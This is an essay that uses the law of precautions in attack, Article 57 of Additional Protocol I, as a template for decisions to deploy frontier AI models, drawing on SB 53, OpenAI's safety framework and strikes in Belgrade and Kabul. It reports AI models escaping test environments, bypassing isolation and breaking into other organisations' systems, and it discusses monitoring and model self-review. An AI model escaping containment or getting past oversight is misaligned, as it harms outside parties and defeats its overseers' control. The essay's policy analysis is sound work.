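# The law of precautions in attack as a template for decisions to deploy frontier AI

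## The law of precautions in attack and the decision to deploy an AI model

Precautions in attack are the steps an armed force must take to spare civilians when it plans, decides on or carries out an attack. They are part of international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. Their main treaty text is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

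A company that has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time, faces a loosely similar choice. It expects to gain from deploying the model, but people with no part in the decision may be harmed, and nobody can say beforehand how many or how badly. Armed forces have had a written procedure for such choices for almost fifty years, while AI developers have mostly written their own, and only recently. The military procedure might give structure to the AI decision, but nobody appears to have set out the comparison in full, so each pairing of a military duty with a step in deployment is an argument that still needs testing. The comparison covers only the procedure, not whether armies may lawfully use AI in war.

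### What Article 57 requires

The law permits attacks on military objectives only. This rule is in Article 48 of *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The article requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations accordingly. Article 49 defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, so a unit that shells the enemy to cover its own retreat has the same duties as one that advances.

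A lawful strike on an ammunition depot may also bring down the flats next door and kill civilians. The proportionality rule permits such incidental harm unless it is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) explains that an attacker whose strike is otherwise lawful must still take steps to avoid or reduce the harm. A commander who does not know what a building contains or who lives beside it can hardly apply the rules of distinction and proportionality. The duty to take precautions requires the commander to find out and to act on the answer.

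Article 57 lists the duties in this order:

- Constant care (paragraph 1): in all military operations, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects.
- Verify (paragraph 2(a)(i)): those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military and that no rule protects it.
- Choose means (paragraph 2(a)(ii)): they must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and tactics to avoid incidental harm, or at least to keep it to a minimum.
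- Refrain (paragraph 2(a)(iii)): they must not launch an attack if they would expect excessive incidental harm from it.
- Cancel or suspend (paragraph 2(b)): the attacker must call off or halt an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive.
- Warn (paragraph 2(c)): the attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.
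- Choose the less dangerous target (paragraph 3): where several military targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must pick the one that seems likely to put civilians in least danger.

"Feasible" roughly means practicable at the time. In a declaration reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, Algeria tied the word's meaning to the circumstances, information and means then available.

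In the depot case, planners would seek recent imagery to confirm that the building still holds ammunition. They would look for a smaller bomb, or a time when the flats are empty. They would drop the plan if the deaths they still expected were excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the depot. If destroying a second depot in open country offered about the same advantage, they would have to strike that one instead. An attack can therefore pass the proportionality test and still break the law, because the attacker could have used a weapon that would have killed fewer people.

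Paragraphs 2 and 3 apply to attacks, but paragraph 1 applies to "military operations", which include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. Many readers treat paragraph 1 as a statement of good intentions that has legal weight only when read with the more concrete duties. Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that its wider scope implies obligations of its own. Paragraph 4 uses looser wording, "all reasonable precautions", for operations at sea or in the air, and paragraph 5 rules out reading the article as authorising attacks on civilians.

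The defender also has duties. Article 58 obliges each party to protect the civilians under its own control against the effects of attacks, as the aid organisation Diakonia notes in its guide to the principle.

### Who is bound, and which texts carry weight

The Protocol entered into force on 7 December 1978. It binds the states that have joined it, which numbered 175 in June 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey have not signed.

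States that have not joined the treaty still have duties under customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. A 2005 ICRC study by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck lists the duty of constant care and feasible precautions as Rule 15 of customary humanitarian law and elaborates on it in Rules 16 to 21. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, which the Department of Defense includes in its *Law of War Manual*. But this duty rests on the United States' own reading of customary law, and the exact wording of Article 57 does not bind American forces.

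The texts on this law do not have equal standing, so anyone who borrows from it has to know which kind of text supports each point. The treaty binds its parties, and Quéguiner insists that Article 57 contains obligatory standards of conduct, so a state is internationally responsible for a breach. The ICRC's Commentary on the Protocol explains the treaty article by article. Lawyers rely on it heavily but are free to reject it, because it is not binding. Quéguiner rejects its view that the duty to verify targets was new in 1977, because he regards that duty as a codification of existing law. The 2005 study is evidence of customary law, and states that read the record differently can challenge it. A military manual instructs the forces of the state that issues it and shows others how that state understands its obligations.

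The earliest treaties on armed conflict already contained the duty to warn, but lawyers had to base the general duty to take precautions on custom and on broad readings of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Delegates to a diplomatic conference that ran from 1974 to 1977 then wrote down each precaution.

None of these texts binds a company that releases an AI model in peacetime, but the company could draw on the order of the steps and the long argument over how to apply them.

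### The decision to deploy

A deployment decision is a developer's decision to put a model into use, and most frontier models go through several. After training, staff may use the model inside the company, for instance to write code or run research. A restricted release gives chosen outsiders access under conditions that the developer can change or withdraw. A general release opens the model to the public, usually on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still monitor use and add safeguards. An open-weights release lets anyone download the model's weights, the numerical parameters adjusted during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. After that, the developer can no longer recall the model.

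When deployment begins depends partly on how it is defined. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA's copy) counts a model as deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. It excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. But it also requires large developers to describe how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

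Events in 2026 support the second half of that rule. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* OpenAI's disclosure that the model behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. A model can harm outsiders before it has any customers, so the comparison should cover the decision to run a model internally as well as the decision to release it.

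Developers govern deployment decisions through safety frameworks, which are published rules about the risks a company tests for and what must be true before it deploys a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a typical example. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. OpenAI has defined three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

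Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs tests for which it has set in advance the scores that would indicate a new tier. It adds evidence from outside experts and from testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and then makes what it calls a holistic judgement. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

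That is recognisably a sequence of precautions, though the developer itself decides how much risk is acceptable. The field has no agreed standard to hold it to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing these risks and concludes that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management, or may even undermine it. The paper treats deployment decisions as an open problem and deliberately proposes no solutions, which leaves room for a procedure from another field.

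In December 2026 the binding rules on developers mostly concern disclosure. Under SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million whose model took more than 10^26 computing operations to train must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new model. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. No California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic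 risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI uses one framework for both the Code and SB 53. American federal policy is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to models and disclaims any licensing regime (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Forlini (2026) reports that the White House will show its procedure for vetting models only to companies that may take part. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

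### Pairing the duties

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I covers more of the decision to release a model than Article 36 does, although Article 36 looks closer to a product launch. Article 36 obliges a state that develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It sets out no steps for making that determination, and it concerns only legality. A developer whose release breaks no law still has to decide how to release the model, whom to tell and when to pull it back, and Article 57 divides these matters into separate duties.

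The table pairs each duty with its most likely counterpart, though every pairing is a hypothesis. The right-hand column gives the closest match, often a partial one, in SB 53 or OpenAI's framework.

| Duty in Article 57 | Hypothesised counterpart in deployment | Nearest existing rule or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Attend to the safety of outsiders from training onward, internal use included | SB 53 requires frameworks to cover risks from internal use |
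| Verify the target | Establish what the model can do, and who will use it for what, before deployment | OpenAI tests models against its risk tiers |
| Choose means and methods | Pick the release route and safeguards that do least harm for the purpose | OpenAI fits its safeguards to the way it releases a model |
| Refrain if harm would be excessive | Hold the model back if the expected harm is excessive for the expected benefit | OpenAI applies a ceiling on remaining risk, with no stated weighing against benefit |
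| Cancel or suspend | Restrict, pause or withdraw the model when new facts undo the case for deploying it | OpenAI records conditions under which its reasoning may stop holding |
| Warn | Tell the people at risk early enough for them to prepare | SB 53 requires a public report, which may appear at the moment of release |
| Choose the less dangerous target | Where several models or products would bring similar benefit, deploy the one that endangers people least | Absent from the list of topics that SB 53 requires a framework to cover |

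## Who must decide, and how much care counts as feasible

The duties to verify the target and to choose the least harmful means require only what is feasible, but the duty to refrain from an excessive attack has no such limit. If planners can find no feasible way to reduce the expected harm to a lawful level, they must not attack the target, however hard they tried.

### What "feasible" means

Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible". The usual definition comes from a 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons, under which feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and Canada used nearly the same words in their declarations on joining Additional Protocol I. Yashyna (2018), in *Precautions in Attack Under International Humanitarian Law*, lists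 ten states whose declarations interpret "feasible" and "military advantage".

A 1996 treaty on landmines adds examples of relevant circumstances. Anyone who lays mines must consider how the minefield will affect civilians for as long as it exists, whether fences or signs would protect them, and whether an alternative to mines is available. Mines stay dangerous after the soldiers have left, so this list may suit an open-weights release better than any rule written for bombs.

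Lawyers disagree most about "military considerations". Some delegations to the conference that drafted the Protocol wanted these to include every circumstance relevant to the success of military operations. The ICRC's Commentary calls that too broad, because an attacker could use the success of the operation as an excuse to neglect the duty to civilians.

Danger to the attacker's own forces is a harder case. Suppose an attacker could map an enemy network before a cyberattack, but the mapping might reveal information that would help the enemy hit back. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of how the law of war applies to cyber operations, discusses this example. A majority of its experts would let the attacker consider the danger when deciding whether the mapping is feasible. The majority would not count the safety of the attacker's forces as part of the military advantage that can justify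 civilian harm, though a minority would. On the majority's view, danger to the attacker's forces can excuse skipping a particular precaution, but it cannot justify more civilian deaths.

NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 raised the same problem. For part of the campaign, aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, so pilots could not always verify a target by eye. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found that flying so high was not inherently unlawful, but that commanders still had to take practicable steps to tell military targets from civilian ones. How much extra danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians is still unsettled.

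Quéguiner reads an army's duty to verify as a duty to use the most effective means reasonably available, and finds no obligation to possess sophisticated reconnaissance. Yashyna concludes that technologically advanced forces must meet a different standard from less advanced ones. This is fair to poor armies, but it also gives any army a reason not to buy a better sensor, since the purchase would add to its duties. Financial cost may also affect what counts as feasible. Yashyna notes that a study group of the International Law Association examined it as a factor.

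The treaty requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air. The Tallinn Manual applies this standard only to operations not directed against targets on land, so an air raid on a city still requires feasible precautions. The ICRC's Commentary describes "reasonable" as slightly less demanding than "feasible", and the practical difference is probably small. The choice of word could matter more for a developer, because "reasonable" invites a comparison with what other companies do, and "feasible" with what the developer itself could have done. British workplace law uses a variant, "reasonably practicable".

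### Who plans or decides

The duties to verify, to choose means and to refrain fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland once entered a reservation limiting these duties to battalion commanders and above, but withdrew it in 2005. Yashyna argues that they bind anyone with discretion over how to launch the attack, whatever their rank. Yashyna also argues that the phrase does not restrict the rest of the article, so the duties to take constant care and to warn can bind other people.

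Most attacks involve many people, few of whom see the target. Quéguiner finds separate liability at each link in the chain of decisions. Intelligence services are responsible if they supply unreliable information, and commanders who receive reliable information are responsible if they still decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Some armed forces also refer the decision to more senior officers as the casualty estimate rises.

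Under the law, people who review such a decision afterwards are supposed to judge it without relying on their knowledge of how it turned out. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he feared a Soviet pursuit. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, holding that the situation as it appeared to him at the time could justify the decision, even if he had judged it wrongly.

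A commander's judgment must also be reasonable, not just sincere. In 2003 a trial chamber of the Yugoslav tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the chamber asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The same test can be applied to precautions. A commander who honestly believed a building was empty but had ignored the surveillance footage would fail it.

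State declarations differ on which information counts. Austria treats the information "actually available" to the commander as decisive. Britain refers to information "reasonably available". Britain's wording is better for a standard on AI deployment because it gives decision-makers no reason to avoid gathering information.

### Whether a person must do the analysis

Article 57 requires an analysis, and some lawyers conclude that a machine could do it. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that the law does not require a human to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon, because people can make the necessary value judgements beforehand, for instance by setting how much civilian harm is acceptable. If the machine identified targets more accurately than an officer could, using it might be a feasible precaution.

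The opposing view starts from the words "those who plan or decide". The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of armed conflict presupposes human agents and human judgement. A machine cannot stand trial, and a threshold someone set a month earlier may not amount to a decision about the people now in front of the weapon.

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* places the obligations on persons, not on weapons. A machine may therefore do much of the analysis, but a person still owes the duty and is accountable for relying on the result. This seems the right rule for AI developers to adopt, and they already need one.

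Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which the company's own model comments on the argument that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds in the review a worry he shares, that a company which knows what it will measure may end up managing the measurement.

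Anthropic also had outside human reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the same part of the report for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

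A model's review can catch errors cheaply, so a developer that has such a reviewer should probably use it. But the review is weak evidence about misalignment, because if Anthropic had missed a serious flaw in its models, the reviewing model might share it. Whoever approves deployment therefore cannot fulfill the duty by pointing to the model's approval.

### Who signs off at a developer

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets up a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews a model's test results and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. One person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board can review and reverse a decision.

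In May 2026 OpenAI described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

By analogy with the military rule, the chief executive is the person who decides, and the advisory group is among those who plan. If Yashyna is right about discretion, the duty also applies to the staff who choose which tests to run on the model and how rigorous to make them. The framework gives these staff tasks but does not make clear who is responsible if a test misses something.

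OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, has since proposed something closer to Quéguiner's chain, though for training. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that several senior managers would review the argument and each could veto the run. The executives responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

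A duty needs a holder whom others can identify, but at many other companies an outsider cannot tell who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from established risk management. The median score was 18% overall and zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. These scores measure what companies wrote down, and some companies may be better organised than their documents suggest.

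### Launch dates, cost and lost sales

A developer could argue that commercial pressure is one of the "circumstances at the time", and the definition of feasible is broad enough to allow this. If armies may consider danger to their own troops and perhaps expense, a company might expect to consider its budget. But launch dates, the cost of safeguards and lost sales are different kinds of pressure and should be treated differently.

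Cost is the strongest reason for calling a safeguard infeasible. A safeguard that would consume most of a company's computing power for a tiny reduction in risk is not practicable. But the threshold for excusing a frontier developer on these grounds should be high, because it is the equivalent of a technologically advanced army. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system samples every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI has made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, so a precaution that uses this much extra computing is evidently feasible for OpenAI.

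The system was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Galić test judges that estimate on the information available at the time, so OpenAI would have to show that a reasonably well-informed developer could have made the same one. OpenAI's own framework makes that harder to show, because it treats any one-off measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may turn out to do.

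A launch date is usually a weaker reason for limiting precautions than a military deadline. The enemy's movements often set an army's deadline, as when a convoy will be gone by morning, whereas a developer usually sets its own date and so causes its own lack of time. But if attackers were already exploiting a software flaw that a new model could help repair, delay would harm outsiders, and a restricted release to the people doing the repairs might be justified with less testing than a general release would need.

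OpenAI's framework says the company relies on tests that scale partly because it deploys models more often. It runs automated tests on every covered model and reserves deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or work with outside experts, for cases where its advisory group wants more evidence. OpenAI also promises outside evaluation of models that warrant deeper testing "when available and feasible", but doesn't say what would make it infeasible. A developer that adopted the legal definition of feasibility would have to say what prevented the evaluation.

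Lost sales should not count towards feasibility. They correspond to the success of a military operation, which the ICRC's Commentary was reluctant to count, and if they counted in full, the most profitable launches would require the least care. The benefits of a release, commercial or otherwise, belong in the later comparison with expected harm. A developer that could not afford adequate safeguards would be excused for lacking them, but it would still have no excuse for launching, because the duty to refrain has no feasibility limit.

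Companies have accepted such losses. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, so OpenAI slowed its release without assurance that its rival would do the same.

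### When a rival drops its safeguards

Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, an enemy's violations do not release the other side from its obligations to civilians, expressly including the precautions in Article 57. An attacker owes these duties to the civilians, who did not commit the violations. If the enemy hides an ammunition depot beneath a block of flats, the attacker must still consider whether it can use a smaller bomb.

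Britain did not accept this unconditionally. When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures that Article 51 would otherwise prohibit. It could use them only to make the enemy stop, and only after giving a formal warning and deciding at the highest level of government. The measures would have to end once the violations stopped.

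The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical capability opens a new route to such harm.

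The company must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's and share evidence for that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the revisions to the framework divided safety experts.

The advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary deployment are sufficient. This step does not require a public announcement. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers, not only OpenAI, measure risk relative to competitors.

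These provisions rest on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other available models and tools already pose. A defender of the idea can argue from Article 57, which requires precautions in order to avoid or reduce harm. Suppose a rival has published the weights of a model that is as good as OpenAI's at helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Anyone OpenAI turns away can download the rival's model instead. OpenAI's refusals would then prevent no attacks but still obstruct vaccine researchers, and its monitoring would use computing power without any benefit.

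It is hard to call a precaution a duty if it protects nobody. If the careful developer also withdrew from the market, it would lose its customers and some of its influence over the rest of the industry to the careless one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

Article 51(8) does not refute the marginal-risk argument. It prevents an attacker from reasoning that the enemy broke the rules and so the attacker may too, but the attacker may still consider facts that the enemy's violations have created. For example, if the enemy has already driven everyone out of the flats, nobody is left there to warn. The marginal-risk argument is also about facts, and OpenAI's condition on overall risk tests the relevant one.

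But the facts will justify relaxation less often than the clause suggests. One reason is that a rival's model can replace OpenAI's only for someone who wants to misuse it. If OpenAI's own model escapes control and damages other people's systems, an equally dangerous model elsewhere does not reduce that damage. The clause still covers every capability category the framework tracks, including AI systems that improve themselves.

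The argument also depends on how the rival released its model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still add safeguards later, and if OpenAI has relaxed its own by then, those will need to be restored too. The argument is strongest when the rival has released open weights, because nobody can recall them.

Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose five developers' safeguards each block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, until one developer's rate falls to 60. The other four could each drop to 61 and still block more than the weakest. Each could say that its change added little risk, since determined users could already turn to the weakest model. The public would then face five poorly safeguarded models instead of one, and the next developer would start from a worse baseline. Stelling and colleagues warn that relative measures could lead to this kind of collective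 weakening.

The legal rule does have some force here, because the requirement to stay ahead of the rival makes what OpenAI owes to outsiders depend partly on the rival's conduct, which Article 51(8) is meant to prevent. The British reservation at least had an end point, whereas OpenAI's clause does not provide for restoring the safeguards once the rival improves. A developer could keep the sound part of the argument by retaining the test of overall risk but measuring against a fixed date instead of the rival. OpenAI already uses a fixed date elsewhere in the framework, where it defines High biological and chemical capability by comparison with the tools available in 2021.

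The rule borrowed from Article 51(8) also presupposes a law that binds both sides, whereas a developer that releases a model without safeguards may not be violating any law. OpenAI's November post proposes shared standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each successive capability threshold. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Under common rules, a developer could report a rival's laxity as a breach and would have less reason to match it. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

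## Verifying before acting

Deploying a model involves no target in the military sense, so a developer has to work out what it would verify before it can apply the duty to verify a target.

### What planners check

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks contributes by its nature, but a house contributes only while fighters use it or intend to. A planner who knows only that the house held weapons last month does not know enough to attack it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, add that attackers often overlook the requirement of advantage. Enemy troops may one day cross a remote bridge, but destroying it might hardly hinder them.

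People are harder to classify than buildings. An attacker may target enemy soldiers at almost any time, but civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A drone crew watching a man dig a hole beside a road has to decide whether he is planting a bomb.

The evidence comes from satellite and aerial imagery, intercepted communications, informants and troops who can see the target. It is stronger when it is recent and when several independent sources agree. For example, live video of a commander entering a building is better evidence than an informant's tip from several days ago that he will be there.

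American forces adopted a standard called positive identification for ground combat in Afghanistan and Iraq, defining it as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed threshold that the law does not contain, and they note that commanders sometimes use the standard to demand more than the law requires. In 2013 the Obama administration went further for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, requiring "near certainty" about the target and near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt.

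Analysts may also watch a person or place for hours or weeks to learn who comes and goes and when, which they call establishing a pattern of life. This can expose a mistaken identification or show when the neighbours are out. But an analyst who already suspects someone can see ordinary errands as sinister.

Planners also check proposed targets against no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and other protected sites. This check can identify a protected site only if someone has listed it at the correct location.

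### When doubt remains

If these checks leave a person's status in doubt, that person counts as a civilian under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes and schools.

Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. Read literally, they would bar an attack if there were any doubt, but states have never fought that way. The drafters rejected a proposal by Belgium and Britain to let the presumption lapse once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that a person was about to commit a hostile act. Under Britain's current military manual, people get the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", and the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A manual on air and missile warfare frames the question as what doubt would make a reasonable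 attacker hold back.

The United States long resisted the presumption. The 2016 edition of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that the presumption was customary law, though it prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Under the department's July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. This brings the American position much closer to the treaty, but does not specify how strong the information must be.

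Schmitt and Schauss argue that no single threshold exists, because the certainty required depends on what is at stake. On their account an attack is lawful, as far as identification goes, when

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

The probability of achieving the effect depends on how likely the identification is to be right, how likely the strike is to kill or damage the target, and how closely that loss is linked to the wider effect the attacker wants. Killing an insurgent leader may achieve little if the group would name a replacement within a day. The probability of unintended harm is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the strike works.

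For a strike on a person, the chance that it works is usually the same on both sides and cancels out. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is right, *A* the value of the effect, *H* the harm if the person is a civilian, and *n* the link between the death and the effect, from 0 to 1. The condition then becomes

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *nA*).

If *n* is 1 and the harm of a mistake is four times the value of success, the attacker has to be more than 80% sure. If the value of success is four times the harm, the threshold falls to 20%, so the attacker may strike someone who is probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically and accept that mere speculation can never justify an attack, but they also say that a valuable enough target may merit an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification.

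The legal scholar Adil Haque sets a firmer minimum. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief. Above that minimum, Haque also lets the required certainty vary with the stakes, but he raises it steeply for less valuable targets because he considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this imports moral philosophy into the law. They may be right about current law, but a developer is choosing a rule to adopt, and Haque's minimum excludes the 20% case.

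### Belgrade and Kabul

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that an officer had the right street address for the headquarters but had located it on a map using a method meant for land navigation. The method relied on how house numbers ran along nearby streets, and it led to the wrong building.

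The databases used to validate targets should have revealed the error, but they still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location in the databases. The review process caught neither mistake. One intelligence officer questioned whether the building was the procurement headquarters and raised this with colleagues, but nobody with the power to stop the strike acted on it. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

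The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 failed for almost the opposite reason, since the crew had plenty of fresh information. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. American drones followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts took his stops and the containers he loaded, which held water, as signs of a bomb plot. A missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

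Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of law. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended steps against confirmation bias, including a team to challenge the strike cell's assessment as it formed.

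More surveillance would not necessarily have saved Ahmadi, because the analysts fitted each new observation to their original suspicion. In Belgrade, checking more databases would not have helped, because they shared the same error. Extra checks are useful only if they can fail independently of the first one. Someone also needs the job of doubting the identification and the authority to delay the strike.

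The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 that included measures against misidentification and cognitive bias, but it has since reduced the staff for this work. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite the department's own figures, which show that the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year.

### What a developer would verify

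A developer needs to know what its model can do and tends to do, whether the safeguards work, and who is using the model. Tests of the model get most of the attention, but they are more like the legal review of a new weapon under Article 36 than the verification of a target.

A weapons reviewer studies a weapon's design, effects and accuracy in trials before anyone has chosen a target for it. The reviewer asks whether the weapon's normal or expected use would break the law, for instance because nobody could aim it at a specific objective. Only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews, although the United States, which is not bound by Article 36, has done so since the 1970s. A developer that tests a model before release similarly relies on the result for all later uses. The ICRC advises states to repeat the review if they modify the weapon, and a developer should likewise repeat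 its tests when it updates a model.

The comparison is weaker for misuse. According to the ICRC's Commentary, a state need not foresee every misuse of a weapon, since almost any weapon can be misused. A frontier developer cannot rely on that excuse, because its safety framework covers misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine with it. They also find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

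Shoker and Dorsey similarly argue that a language model used in military targeting may do well on a fixed benchmark but perform quite differently when officers have only seconds to check each suggestion. They would therefore test the model together with its data, interface, staff and pace of work, and require proof before deployment that the whole system can operate within the law.

Vetting users is closer to Article 57 because the developer has to judge a particular applicant or request on current information and can check the applicant's claims against independent sources. In a 2025 document, Anthropic says it manually vets users who receive access without certain output filters. It examines whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how they protect information.

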